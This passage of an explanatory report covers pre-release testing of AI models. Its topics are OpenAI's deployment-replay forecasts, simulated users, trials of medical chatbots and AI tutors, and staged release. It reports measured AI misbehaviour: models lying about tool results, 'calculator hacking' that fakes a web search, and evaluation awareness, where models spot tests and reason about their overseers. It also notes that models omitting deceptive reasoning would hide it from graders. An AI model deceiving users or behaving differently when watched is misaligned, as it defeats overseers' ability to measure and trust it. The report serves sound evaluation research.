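Replay also forecasts the rate itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because some categories are hundreds of times more common than others, and anyone who knew their usual order would get a high correlation.

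The hardest test compared replay's forecasts with the previous model's rates. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so there was no overall gain (p = 0.657). Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer in 8. A developer can't know before release which categories those will be, but replay can predict changes that would be missed by reusing the previous model's rates.

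The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release. After the release, but before looking at the results, they updated the forecasts using an improved procedure. Once they had seen the results, they found and corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing against. Both corrections made replay look worse. The p-value for its advantage over the challenging prompts in forecasting rates rose from 0.006 to 0.047, and Williams and colleagues write that the corrected result shouldn't count as confirmation.

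The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

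Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which would be valuable to know before a launch. The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, making the forecast about 21 times too low. Assuming no change would have been much more accurate. Emotional reliance, which may do its harm slowly, also rose sharply when replay had predicted a slight fall.

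The only evidence that the third step works also comes from calculator hacking. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit of replayed conversations would have found it before that release. But the researchers ran the audit after the fact, and the behaviour was fairly common. They had no harder case to try because calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in the period.

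### Where the errors came from

A forecast can miss because the test setup differs from the real product, or because users ask the new model different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying conversations from GPT-5.4's own period of use to GPT-5.4. If F is the forecast from old openings, M the rate on the new model's own openings, and P the rate in real use, then

P/F = (P/M) × (M/F)

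P/M measures the effect of an unfaithful test environment, since the model and the openings come from the same deployment. M/F measures the effect of changed prompts, since only the openings differ. If F is 10 per 100,000, M is 12 and P is 36, the environment accounts for a factor of 3 and the prompts for a factor of 1.2. If M were instead 5 and P were 10, the factors would be 2 and 0.5, which cancel, so the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

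The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the biggest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that ran the model differently from ChatGPT, and they have since fixed it. A developer can look for this kind of problem before release by replaying the current model's conversations to the same model and seeing whether the failure rates match those in real use.

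Prompts change too, even when the model doesn't. The typical variation in failure rates while one model was in use was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models during that time. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest using the most recent conversations. Their small prompt error comes from a run of fairly similar models, but a new feature that lets the chatbot manage bank accounts would bring requests that no old conversation contains.

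### Agents and their tools

Replay is harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times to read files, change them or contact other computers. The files have changed by the time of the test. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model play the tools. When the agent asks to open a file, this tool simulator writes what the computer would have returned. It works better with four aids:

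- the original conversation, so that an identical request gets an identical result, including any error message
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands safely
- a database of past tool requests and their results
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

Williams and colleagues tested the simulator's realism by showing a GPT-5.4 judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asking which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them all, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The tasks came from about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used the company's coding agent, Codex, and for which OpenAI had a full copy of the code. A stronger judge might still find differences, and few hospitals or councils could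 supply such complete records.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast based on internal Codex traffic. In that simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many high-severity warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

### Replay by outsiders

Researchers outside OpenAI can't see its users' conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of anonymised transcripts. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data. With WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time,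 compared with 50% for guessing.

That is a surprisingly good result for conversations that were up to three years old. An outside auditor could use them to learn which failures are common and which are rare, but a 64% success rate is too low to settle which of two models is safer. Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, a difference that could be due to chance. WildChat's conversations came from ChatGPT users, so they may work less well for testing other companies' models.

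### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can distort a measured failure rate even if the test covers the right subjects. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of responses to prompts it treats as real and 0.1% of responses to prompts it treats as tests. If it treats 90% of test prompts and 5% of real prompts as tests, the measured failure rate is 0.19% and the real one is 0.955%, about five times as high.

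Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about the people or systems overseeing it. The ranges below cover several tests.

| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Traditional alignment tests | Traditional capability tests |
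|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.89–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9–76.0% | 0.84–29.1% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. In real traffic, its false alarms often came from people trying out the chatbot or doing homework. Replay avoids most such signs because real people wrote the openings.

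A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and even if it does notice, it may not behave better as a result. The 100% figures therefore don't mean that every traditional result is false. But evaluation awareness has become a more pressing problem. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much of it in GPT-6 Astra that it didn't regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

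Graders of replayed conversations still depend on the model's written reasoning. For example, they count a fabricated fact as deception only when the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was untrue. If later models leave such thoughts out, the measured rate of deception will fall even if they deceive users just as often.

### Replay and the four kinds of hidden failure

Replay can miss failures confined to a small group. If Icelanders used ChatGPT as often as everyone else, they would supply about 230 of 700,000 conversations, so a failure in 1% of their responses would appear only about twice. The published rates aren't broken down by language, age or any other group, so readers can't tell whether a low rate holds for every group.

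For languages, a developer with enough traffic can simply draw 10,000 Icelandic openings instead of 230. It can't do this for people who don't use the product yet, such as the Hausa-speaking callers whom a health ministry plans to move to a chatbot next year.

The ChatGPT samples also left out Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, everything built on the developer interface, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone with a violent partner may well choose a chat that leaves no history. Many of the tools that courts, hospitals and employers use run on Enterprise accounts or the developer interface, and failures there could damage institutions.

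Most of the 20 categories concern misconduct, and none covers honest mistakes or ordinary sycophancy. If GPT-5.4 stated the wrong dose of a medicine by mistake, its answer might not count as a failure under any of them. OpenAI points out that replay could measure any behaviour for which somebody writes a grader, so these gaps are limits of the study rather than the method.

A more basic difficulty is that replay can miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. For new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their audit would find anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. That corresponds to roughly one in 35,000 responses, and a behaviour just below this threshold would occur more than 28,000 times in a billion responses. Williams and colleagues suggest finding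 rarer failures by sampling riskier openings more often, a form of importance sampling. Both they and OpenAI regard replay as an addition to red-teaming and other targeted tests, which are still needed to find rare disasters.

Replay is well suited to finding errors that many systems share, because an auditor could give the same WildChat openings to models from ten companies. Nobody has reported using it that way.

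Slow harm is the hardest for replay to detect, because the new model writes only one answer in each conversation and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. If the new model is more flattering, replay can show the extra flattery in that answer, but it can't show how the user would react, whether she would come back the next day or whether she would gradually stop asking her friends for advice. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were about misbehaviour in single responses, where slow effects would hardly appear.

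### Building a simulated user

A tester can have a language model play the user to see how a conversation continues. The tester describes a person's goals, knowledge and behavior. The model then writes that person's first message, the system under test replies, and the two continue until the simulated user achieves her goal or the conversation reaches a limit. The simulated user can be an 80-year-old who writes in Hausa and keeps talking for 200 turns. *ImpactBench* used simulated users for its tests under pressure, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists mental health tests with adversarial simulated users.

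Invented descriptions tend to be neat, so researchers have also tried to base simulated users on real people. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes RealUserSim, a system that uses 7,275 personas drawn from WildChat. Another approach condenses a real conversation into a description of its user, then simulates the user from that description. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), a language model scored how faithful the results were. When two simulations' scores differed by one point, the model's choice of the better one matched a human's 80.5% of the time, and 97.4% of the time when they differed by three points or more.

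Researchers can also train a model on the users' side of real conversations instead of the assistant's side. This makes it write more like a person and can be very cheap. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) puts the cost of 100 usable conversations at $0.11 with UserLM-2.0, which was trained this way, and $205.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, a test of 50,000 conversations would cost about $55 with UserLM-2.0 and $103,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol. UserLM-2.0 was the best simulator in that comparison, but real conversations still scored 28.2% higher on naturalness and 8.0% higher on how much of the task they covered.

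### Simulated users compared with people

In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that few studies had directly compared simulated and human users in interactive settings. In March 2026, Zhou, Sun and colleagues published a large comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). They had 451 people take the place of the simulated customers in τ-bench, a standard test of customer service agents with tasks such as booking a flight or returning an order. They also had 31 language models play the customers in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent.

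Most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers made the agent's job easier than people did. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. People wrote short messages in 29.0% of their turns and were polite in 15.3%, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% for GPT-4o. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, so the agent seldom had to work out what was missing.

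To compare such habits, Zhou and colleagues used a score that is 100 when the simulator's rate M equals the human rate H and falls towards zero as they diverge:

score = 100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H)

GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, for politeness and about 7 for short messages. The overall score is the average of four scores for kinds of behaviour, one for how often the agent succeeded, and one for how closely the simulator's ratings of the service matched people's. The best simulator scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people, compared with one another in the same way, scored 92.7.

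More capable models were not reliably better simulators, and describing the user more carefully did not solve the problem. In a small experiment, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Asking a simulator for its opinion is also risky. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's replies as much more human than people did and reported more willingness to use the agent again, so its answers would be poor evidence of whether users are satisfied.

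The human benchmark is also imperfect, because the participants were acting out instructions and had nothing at stake. Real customers might be even ruder. They can also give up, which simulated customers in such tests can't do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* points out that the simulated customers' willingness to pursue the goal is fixed in advance. This matters for hidden failures because a person who quietly stops using a bad medical chatbot and never sees a doctor leaves no conversation that shows the failure.

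### Where simulated users flatten differences

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) tested whether one simulated user can stand in for different groups of people. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each tried four of 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench. The researchers had chosen the tasks so that the agent's success rates with simulated users were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%.

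The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the success rates with human and simulated users across six levels of difficulty.

| Participants | Success rate with people | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
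| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The average success rate with simulated users was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English (SAE), but only because errors on easy and hard tasks cancelled out. It was more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with SAE speakers and 33.4% with AAVE speakers. A developer who relied on the simulated users would have seen one success rate for both groups and had no reason to look for a gap.

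The gap between the two American groups remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. They recruited White speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so the study can't show how much of the gap is due to language alone. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance. Part of the calibration error is an artefact, because the tasks that failed in all five simulated runs include some that failed through bad luck and would do better if run again. This affects both American groups equally, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

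The simulated users were generic because the researchers had deliberately removed signs of identity from the tasks. A tester could instead tell simulated users to speak African American Vernacular English, but Seshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding such traits gave mixed results and sometimes produced stereotypes. Telling simulated users to be less polite did narrow the gap for some badly represented groups. This result is more encouraging than that of the experiment with GPT-5-mini, and it suggests that testers have to check each change on each group separately.

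The choice of simulator also affects the result. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 playing the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. In a sample of failed conversations, the researchers blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of those with simulated users and 24.5% of those with real people. Failures with real people more often began with the customer misunderstanding the task or leaving something out. A good agent should cope with some of these mistakes, but a developer who tests only with simulated users may not notice when it fails to.

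Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons between systems, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Testers would therefore still need to recruit some members of any group that tests usually leave out. Simulation could, for example, turn 250 conversations with Hausa speakers into thousands of variations, but it can't replace the original 250. For slow harm, the human check would have to last as long as the harm takes to appear. A simulated user can send a year's worth of messages in an afternoon, but it has no job or friendships for those conversations to affect.

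### Simulated societies

Harm to an institution depends on what many people do at once, so some researchers want to simulate the institution as well. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose using large numbers of AI agents to test simulated public consultations, regulators and other forums before the real ones come under strain. The idea builds on agent-based modelling, in which social scientists give many simulated individuals a few rules and watch what happens to the group.

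A researcher could simulate the town with a threatened school and a park to rename. She would create 10,000 residents with varying opinions, free time and willingness to write, and a council that can read only so many letters a week. She would run the simulation once without chatbots and again with them, then vary the number of residents who use one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest similar questions, such as how many comments it takes before officials can no longer pick out what matters, and what happens to the range of opinions when most people use the same model. They also ask whether a false belief becomes harder to correct the longer a chatbot has encouraged it.

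They would use the answers to help set rules. For instance, if a court that used AI to draft research memos began letting it recommend bail, the rules would automatically require human approval of each recommendation and a way for defendants to appeal. Simulated attacks would help show whether such safeguards take effect early enough.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated public inherits the biases of the model that plays it. Adding more residents doesn't solve this. If the errors of any two residents have a correlation of ρ, then n residents give only as much information about the average as

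n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 10,000 simulated residents are worth about ten. A study of whether chatbots make public opinion more uniform would be especially unreliable, because its public might be too uniform from the start.

Simulated results should be easier to trust when they depend mainly on things people can measure. The time a council needs to read its letters depends mainly on their number and length, which officials can count, while how long a resident keeps believing something false depends on psychology that the model may get wrong. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite work in which language models reproduced the results of social experiments, but the results of famous experiments may have been in the models' training data.

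A better check would be to start the simulation in a past year and compare its results with what happened next. Many councils have records of the letters they received before and after chatbots became common. If the simulated residents can't reproduce the change in those letters, the researcher has little reason to trust the simulation's predictions of how residents will respond to the next model.

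## Trials with people and staged release

A model's benchmark score measures how well it answers complete, well-written questions. A user has to decide what to mention, pick out the part of the answer that matters, believe it and act on it. If each step goes right 80% of the time, even a model that is always correct will help only 41% (0.8⁴) of its users. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that perhaps the biggest weakness of benchmarks is that they leave out how people interpret a model's output and act on it.

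### Chatbots and medical decisions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this gap most clearly, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of a patient with symptoms and asked what the patient should do and which conditions might be responsible. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

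The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 answers, with at most two from any participant. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
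|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chooses the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names a relevant condition while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

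With GPT-4o, 29 percentage points were lost because the model no longer had the full scenario, and at least another 31 because participants didn't pass on what it told them. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. The models made mistakes too. When two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

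Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

Two cheaper tests, medical exam questions and simulated patients, would not have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the trial. The researchers also ran 300 conversations with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best action 57.3% of the time. The simulated patients did well at naming conditions in different scenarios than people did, so a developer could not have used the simulation even to decide which scenarios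 needed more work.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully, or might panic. Comparing users with the models alone is also a little unfair to the users, because a doctor had already decided which details belonged in the scenario. These limitations don't affect the comparison with the control group, because its members read the same scenarios.

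### AI tutors in three settings

A model's benefits also depend on who uses it and how they come to use it. Three randomised trials of AI tutors had very different results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone, where teachers planned lessons around Google's tutor. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied remedial maths classes in Tennessee that used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant based on GPT-4o at the University of Maryland.

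The effects below are in standard deviations (SD). A gain of 0.26 SD moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 pupils in grades 7 and 8 | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Unit of randomisation | 48 classrooms | 53 grades within schools | 30 instructors |
| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
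| Role of the AI | Pairs of pupils used it in half of their maths lessons | Pupils could ask it for help during practice | Students could open it on the course website |
| Comparison group | Usual lessons | Usual remedial classes, often with other software | Usual course |
| Outcome | Test by an outside firm | School district's standard test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD between sections of the same course, −0.29 SD overall |
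| Differences between students | Stronger pupils gained more | None detected | First-generation students lost more than twice as much as others |

Gains in Sierra Leone varied widely around the average. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that a pupil who started one standard deviation (SD) above the average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started the same distance below it gained about 0.06 SD. Grade 8 pupils gained about 0.35 SD, but grade 7 pupils did 0.08 SD worse with the tutor than without it. The grade 7 loss was statistically significant, though only 16 of the classrooms were in that grade. A ministry that saw only the average might buy the tutor for pupils who would not benefit from it.

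In Tennessee, Khanmigo was available in every practice session, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days. Pupils asked it for help in few of the sessions where they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low point out that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor, so the practice may account for most of the gains. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the issue is that most students don't use the tutor the way a keen student would.

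The Maryland result is the hardest to interpret. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that the Maryland paper itself found that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. If those students accounted for the whole drop of 0.29 SD, their grades would have fallen by 1.9 SD on average, enough to move a typical student to the bottom 3% of the class. That is hard to believe, especially as around 40% of them used it only once. Instructors may have taught differently once they knew their students had an assistant. With only 30 instructors, chance differences in how they teach and grade could also explain much of the result. The overall drop is also not statistically significant by the usual standard.

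The trials in Sierra Leone and the United States differed in almost everything besides the country, including the subject, the AI model, the teacher's role, the hours of use and what the comparison group did, so their results don't establish that AI tutors help pupils in Sierra Leone and harm American students. Only two Maryland instructors ended the semester with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it to them.

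Another trial suggests that the setup matters at least as much as the population. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), students also had access to AI, but their instructors had designed how it worked in the course. The students' results rose by 0.32 SD, mostly on supervised exams taken with pen and paper.

To find out which component matters, researchers have to vary it within one population. Gallegos did this at a university where students had an AI assistant for their course, and found that guidance on how to learn with it raised final exam results by 0.21 SD. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district to practice software with or without AI help. They also varied whether pupils had to master each type of problem before moving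 on. Combining AI help with the mastery rule gave the most encouraging results a week later, though these were only marginally significant.

### When one person's use affects another

The medical trial could assign people individually because one participant's chatbot didn't change another's answer. Individual assignment doesn't work when the harm passes through an institution. Suppose a researcher gives a chatbot to a random half of a town's residents, who use it to send the council far more letters. Replies slow down for everyone, so both halves of the town wait equally long and the trial finds no harm. She has to give the chatbot to some whole towns and compare them with towns without it. The same applies to schools where pupils copy from one another and to workplaces where colleagues read one another's reports.

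Statisticians call this cluster randomisation, and it makes a trial much less informative for its size. Pupils in one school share teachers and a neighbourhood, so their results tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between schools. If each school supplies m pupils, the variance of the estimate is larger than it would be with independent pupils by a factor called the design effect:

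design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 schools of 30 pupils and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The 1,500 pupils therefore provide as much information as 1,500/3.9, or about 385, independent pupils. By the same calculation, the 10,000 simulated residents were equivalent to about ten independent ones. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.29 SD. With 1,500 independent pupils, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 SD.

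Adding schools increases the effective sample size far more than adding pupils to each school. Doubling the pupils per school to 60 raises it from 385 to about 435, while doubling the schools to 100 raises it to about 770. Even an unlimited number of pupils in 50 schools would be equivalent to no more than 500 independent pupils.

This explains why the Sierra Leone estimate is so imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, although 1,423 pupils took the tests both before and after. If those pupils had been independent, the interval would have been less than half as wide. In Maryland, if ρ was 0.1, the 2,379 students provided only about as much information as 270 independent students would have.

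When a trial measures harm to institutions, each institution may supply only one result, such as a council's average reply time. A trial with 20 towns could then detect only differences of about 1.25 standard deviations (SD) or more. Detecting a difference of 0.3 SD would take about 350 towns, and researchers could not recruit that many countries to study how chatbots affect national elections.

Finding a comparison group is also difficult. Residents of the control towns can still use ChatGPT, just as Maryland students whose courses lacked the assistant could use other chatbots. So a trial today can usually measure only the effect of a new version or of easier access, not the effect of chatbots as a whole.

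Smaller clusters give a trial more units but make it easier for effects to leak between them. In Sierra Leone, many teachers taught both a class with the AI tutor and one without it. Google and Fab AI stationed a monitor in every school, and they recorded only two cases of a control pupil sitting in on part of a lesson with the tutor. The researchers add that any leakage would make the measured benefit too small. That is true if control pupils also benefited, but a teacher who spent her preparation time on the AI lessons might have neglected her other class, which would make the measured benefit too large.

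### Time, consent and changing models

An eight-week trial can show whether pupils learned more about fractions, but not whether, two years later, they have stopped trying to solve problems by themselves. Google and Fab AI justify their short trial by saying that schools are making decisions now with little evidence, and they present it as a complement to longer research.

Long trials lose participants, often for reasons connected with the outcome. In Tennessee, pupils left the remedial classes when their maths improved, and by the last term 40% of those in the analysis had left. Oreopoulos and Low kept testing them, because otherwise the results would have left out many of the pupils who had gained most. A trial of a medical chatbot should likewise keep following people who stop using it, since some will have stopped because it gave them bad advice.

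The developer may replace a model before a trial of it is finished or published. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* in October 2024, and the paper appeared in February 2026. In Sierra Leone, pupils used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. The researchers allowed the change because ordinary classrooms would also have received the update. Their result therefore combines the effects of both models, and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

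A researcher can avoid this by freezing the model, but the results may then apply only to a model that nobody uses any more. *StudentBench* (2026) suggests another solution. It randomly assigned students to the available AI tutors without telling them which model they had. A trial with this design can add a new model when it comes out and keep some participants on an old one, so the researcher can check whether earlier results still apply.

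Participants in a trial should also know what they are agreeing to. In the Sierra Leone trial, parents and teachers consented, the pupils themselves agreed, and a national ethics committee gave its approval. Consent is harder in cluster trials, because a resident who refuses to use the chatbot or answer the researcher's questions still has to wait for the overloaded council. Local representatives can agree on behalf of the town, but that is weaker than individual consent.

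Being left out can also seem unfair. Teachers in Sierra Leone reported that pupils in other classes wanted to use the tutor, and one teacher told them to be patient until the next term. Giving the control group access after the trial addresses this complaint but prevents later comparisons between the two groups.

Excluding vulnerable people from a trial protects them during testing, but it can leave failures that affect them undetected before release. For example, if a trial excludes everyone with a history of psychosis, its participants may do well even though the system fails for people with that history. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and recommend moving to more realistic conditions once models succeed in those scenarios. For systems used by people in crisis, trials could start with actors, then include patients who are currently well, with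 a clinician watching who can step in at any moment.

### Combining three kinds of test

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme to test models, red-team them and try them out with ordinary users. Its pilot used harmless tasks, such as planning meals or discussing television series without giving away the plot. Weidinger and colleagues list the pilot among the first publicly funded efforts to build shared tools for evaluating AI.

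Suppose a meal planner sometimes suggests peanuts to people allergic to them. In model testing, researchers send it 1,000 scripted requests that clearly mention the allergy, and it fails once. In red teaming, people try to make it fail and succeed in 40% of their attempts. In field testing, people plan their meals for a week, and 3% of them receive a dangerous recipe because they mentioned the allergy only on Monday.

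These invented figures are consistent. The scripted test shows that the planner can account for allergies, the red team shows that its safeguards are weak, and the field test shows how often that weakness matters in ordinary use. Schwartz and colleagues similarly describe red teaming as identifying failures and field testing as measuring their extent. A field test can also record whether people noticed the peanuts before they started cooking.

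Even a good field test usually studies each person separately, so it would catch an AI giving someone a dangerous recipe, but not the effect on local shops if the AI gave half a city the same shopping list.

### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release means giving a model to successively larger sets of users and deciding at each step whether to continue. OpenAI made the term familiar in 2019, when it published four versions of GPT-2 over about nine months, starting with the smallest. Those stages differed in model size, and anyone could download each version. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers can control how many people have access.

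The University of Maryland followed a similar plan. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that before offering the university's assistant to all 40,000 students, the provost asked Liu to study it. Apart from any effect on grades, the university learned from 15 instructors' classes that few students would open the assistant.

The rule of three can help a developer choose the size of each stage. After a stage with no serious failures, a next stage with ten times as many users could still harm about 30 people. A developer unwilling to accept that risk has to grow more slowly. The stages below are only an example.

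| Stage | Users | What to measure | Highest failure rate if no user meets a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed volunteers | 1,000 | Obvious faults, strange tone, misunderstandings | 0.3% |
| Random users | 10,000 | Harm compared with users who keep the old model | 0.03% |
| Random users, with extra from small groups | 100,000 | Rarer harm, and differences between groups | 0.003% |
| Most people in selected towns | 1 million | Effects on schools, clinics and councils | 0.0003% |

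The limits in the last column assume that failures affect users independently and that the users at each stage resemble the wider public. Volunteers often don't, because they tend to be curious about technology and good at writing prompts. They may therefore avoid the misunderstandings that participants in the medical trial had.

The last stage releases a feature to nearly everyone in a few towns, whereas a software company would normally spread early users evenly across the country. If 1% of the residents in every town get a new letter-writing feature, each council receives a few extra letters and notices nothing. Giving it to nearly everyone in 1% of the towns lets those councils experience the full effect while the rest of the country can still avoid it. Choosing the towns at random would turn the release into a cluster trial.

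A developer also needs a stopping rule, a result chosen in advance that will halt the release. Suppose that 2 in 10,000 users of the old model report serious harm each month. The developer might decide to stop a stage with 10,000 users if it receives seven reports. If the new model is no worse than the old one, this rule will halt the release by mistake about once in 200 tries. The rule will stop a model that is five times as harmful 87% of the time, but one that is three times as harmful only 39% of the time. A stage with 100,000 users and a limit of 35 reports would almost certainly catch a threefold increase.

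Checking the results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has about a 19% chance when applied ten times as the data accumulate. Trial statisticians therefore set stricter limits for each check. The larger danger for developers may be that they explain away a bad result because the launch is already under way, so they should write down beforehand how they will respond to the results.

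A staged release can reveal a harm only if the stages last long enough for it to appear. After its A/B test, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o to everyone over two days, too quickly for any effect that takes months to show up between steps. Waiting six months at each of four stages would take two years, and by then the model would be out of date. A practical compromise is to check for fast harm between stages and keep a randomly chosen group on the old model for a year after the full release. Comparing the two groups would reveal slow harm only after most people had been exposed, but the developer could correct it in the next model.

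Finally, the developer must be able to withdraw the model, which means keeping the old version ready and making sure products built on the new one can switch back. A company that publishes its model for download can't recall the copies, so the stages have to come before publication. Withdrawal also doesn't undo a payment an agent has already made or an overdose a patient has already taken.

### The comparison with drug trials

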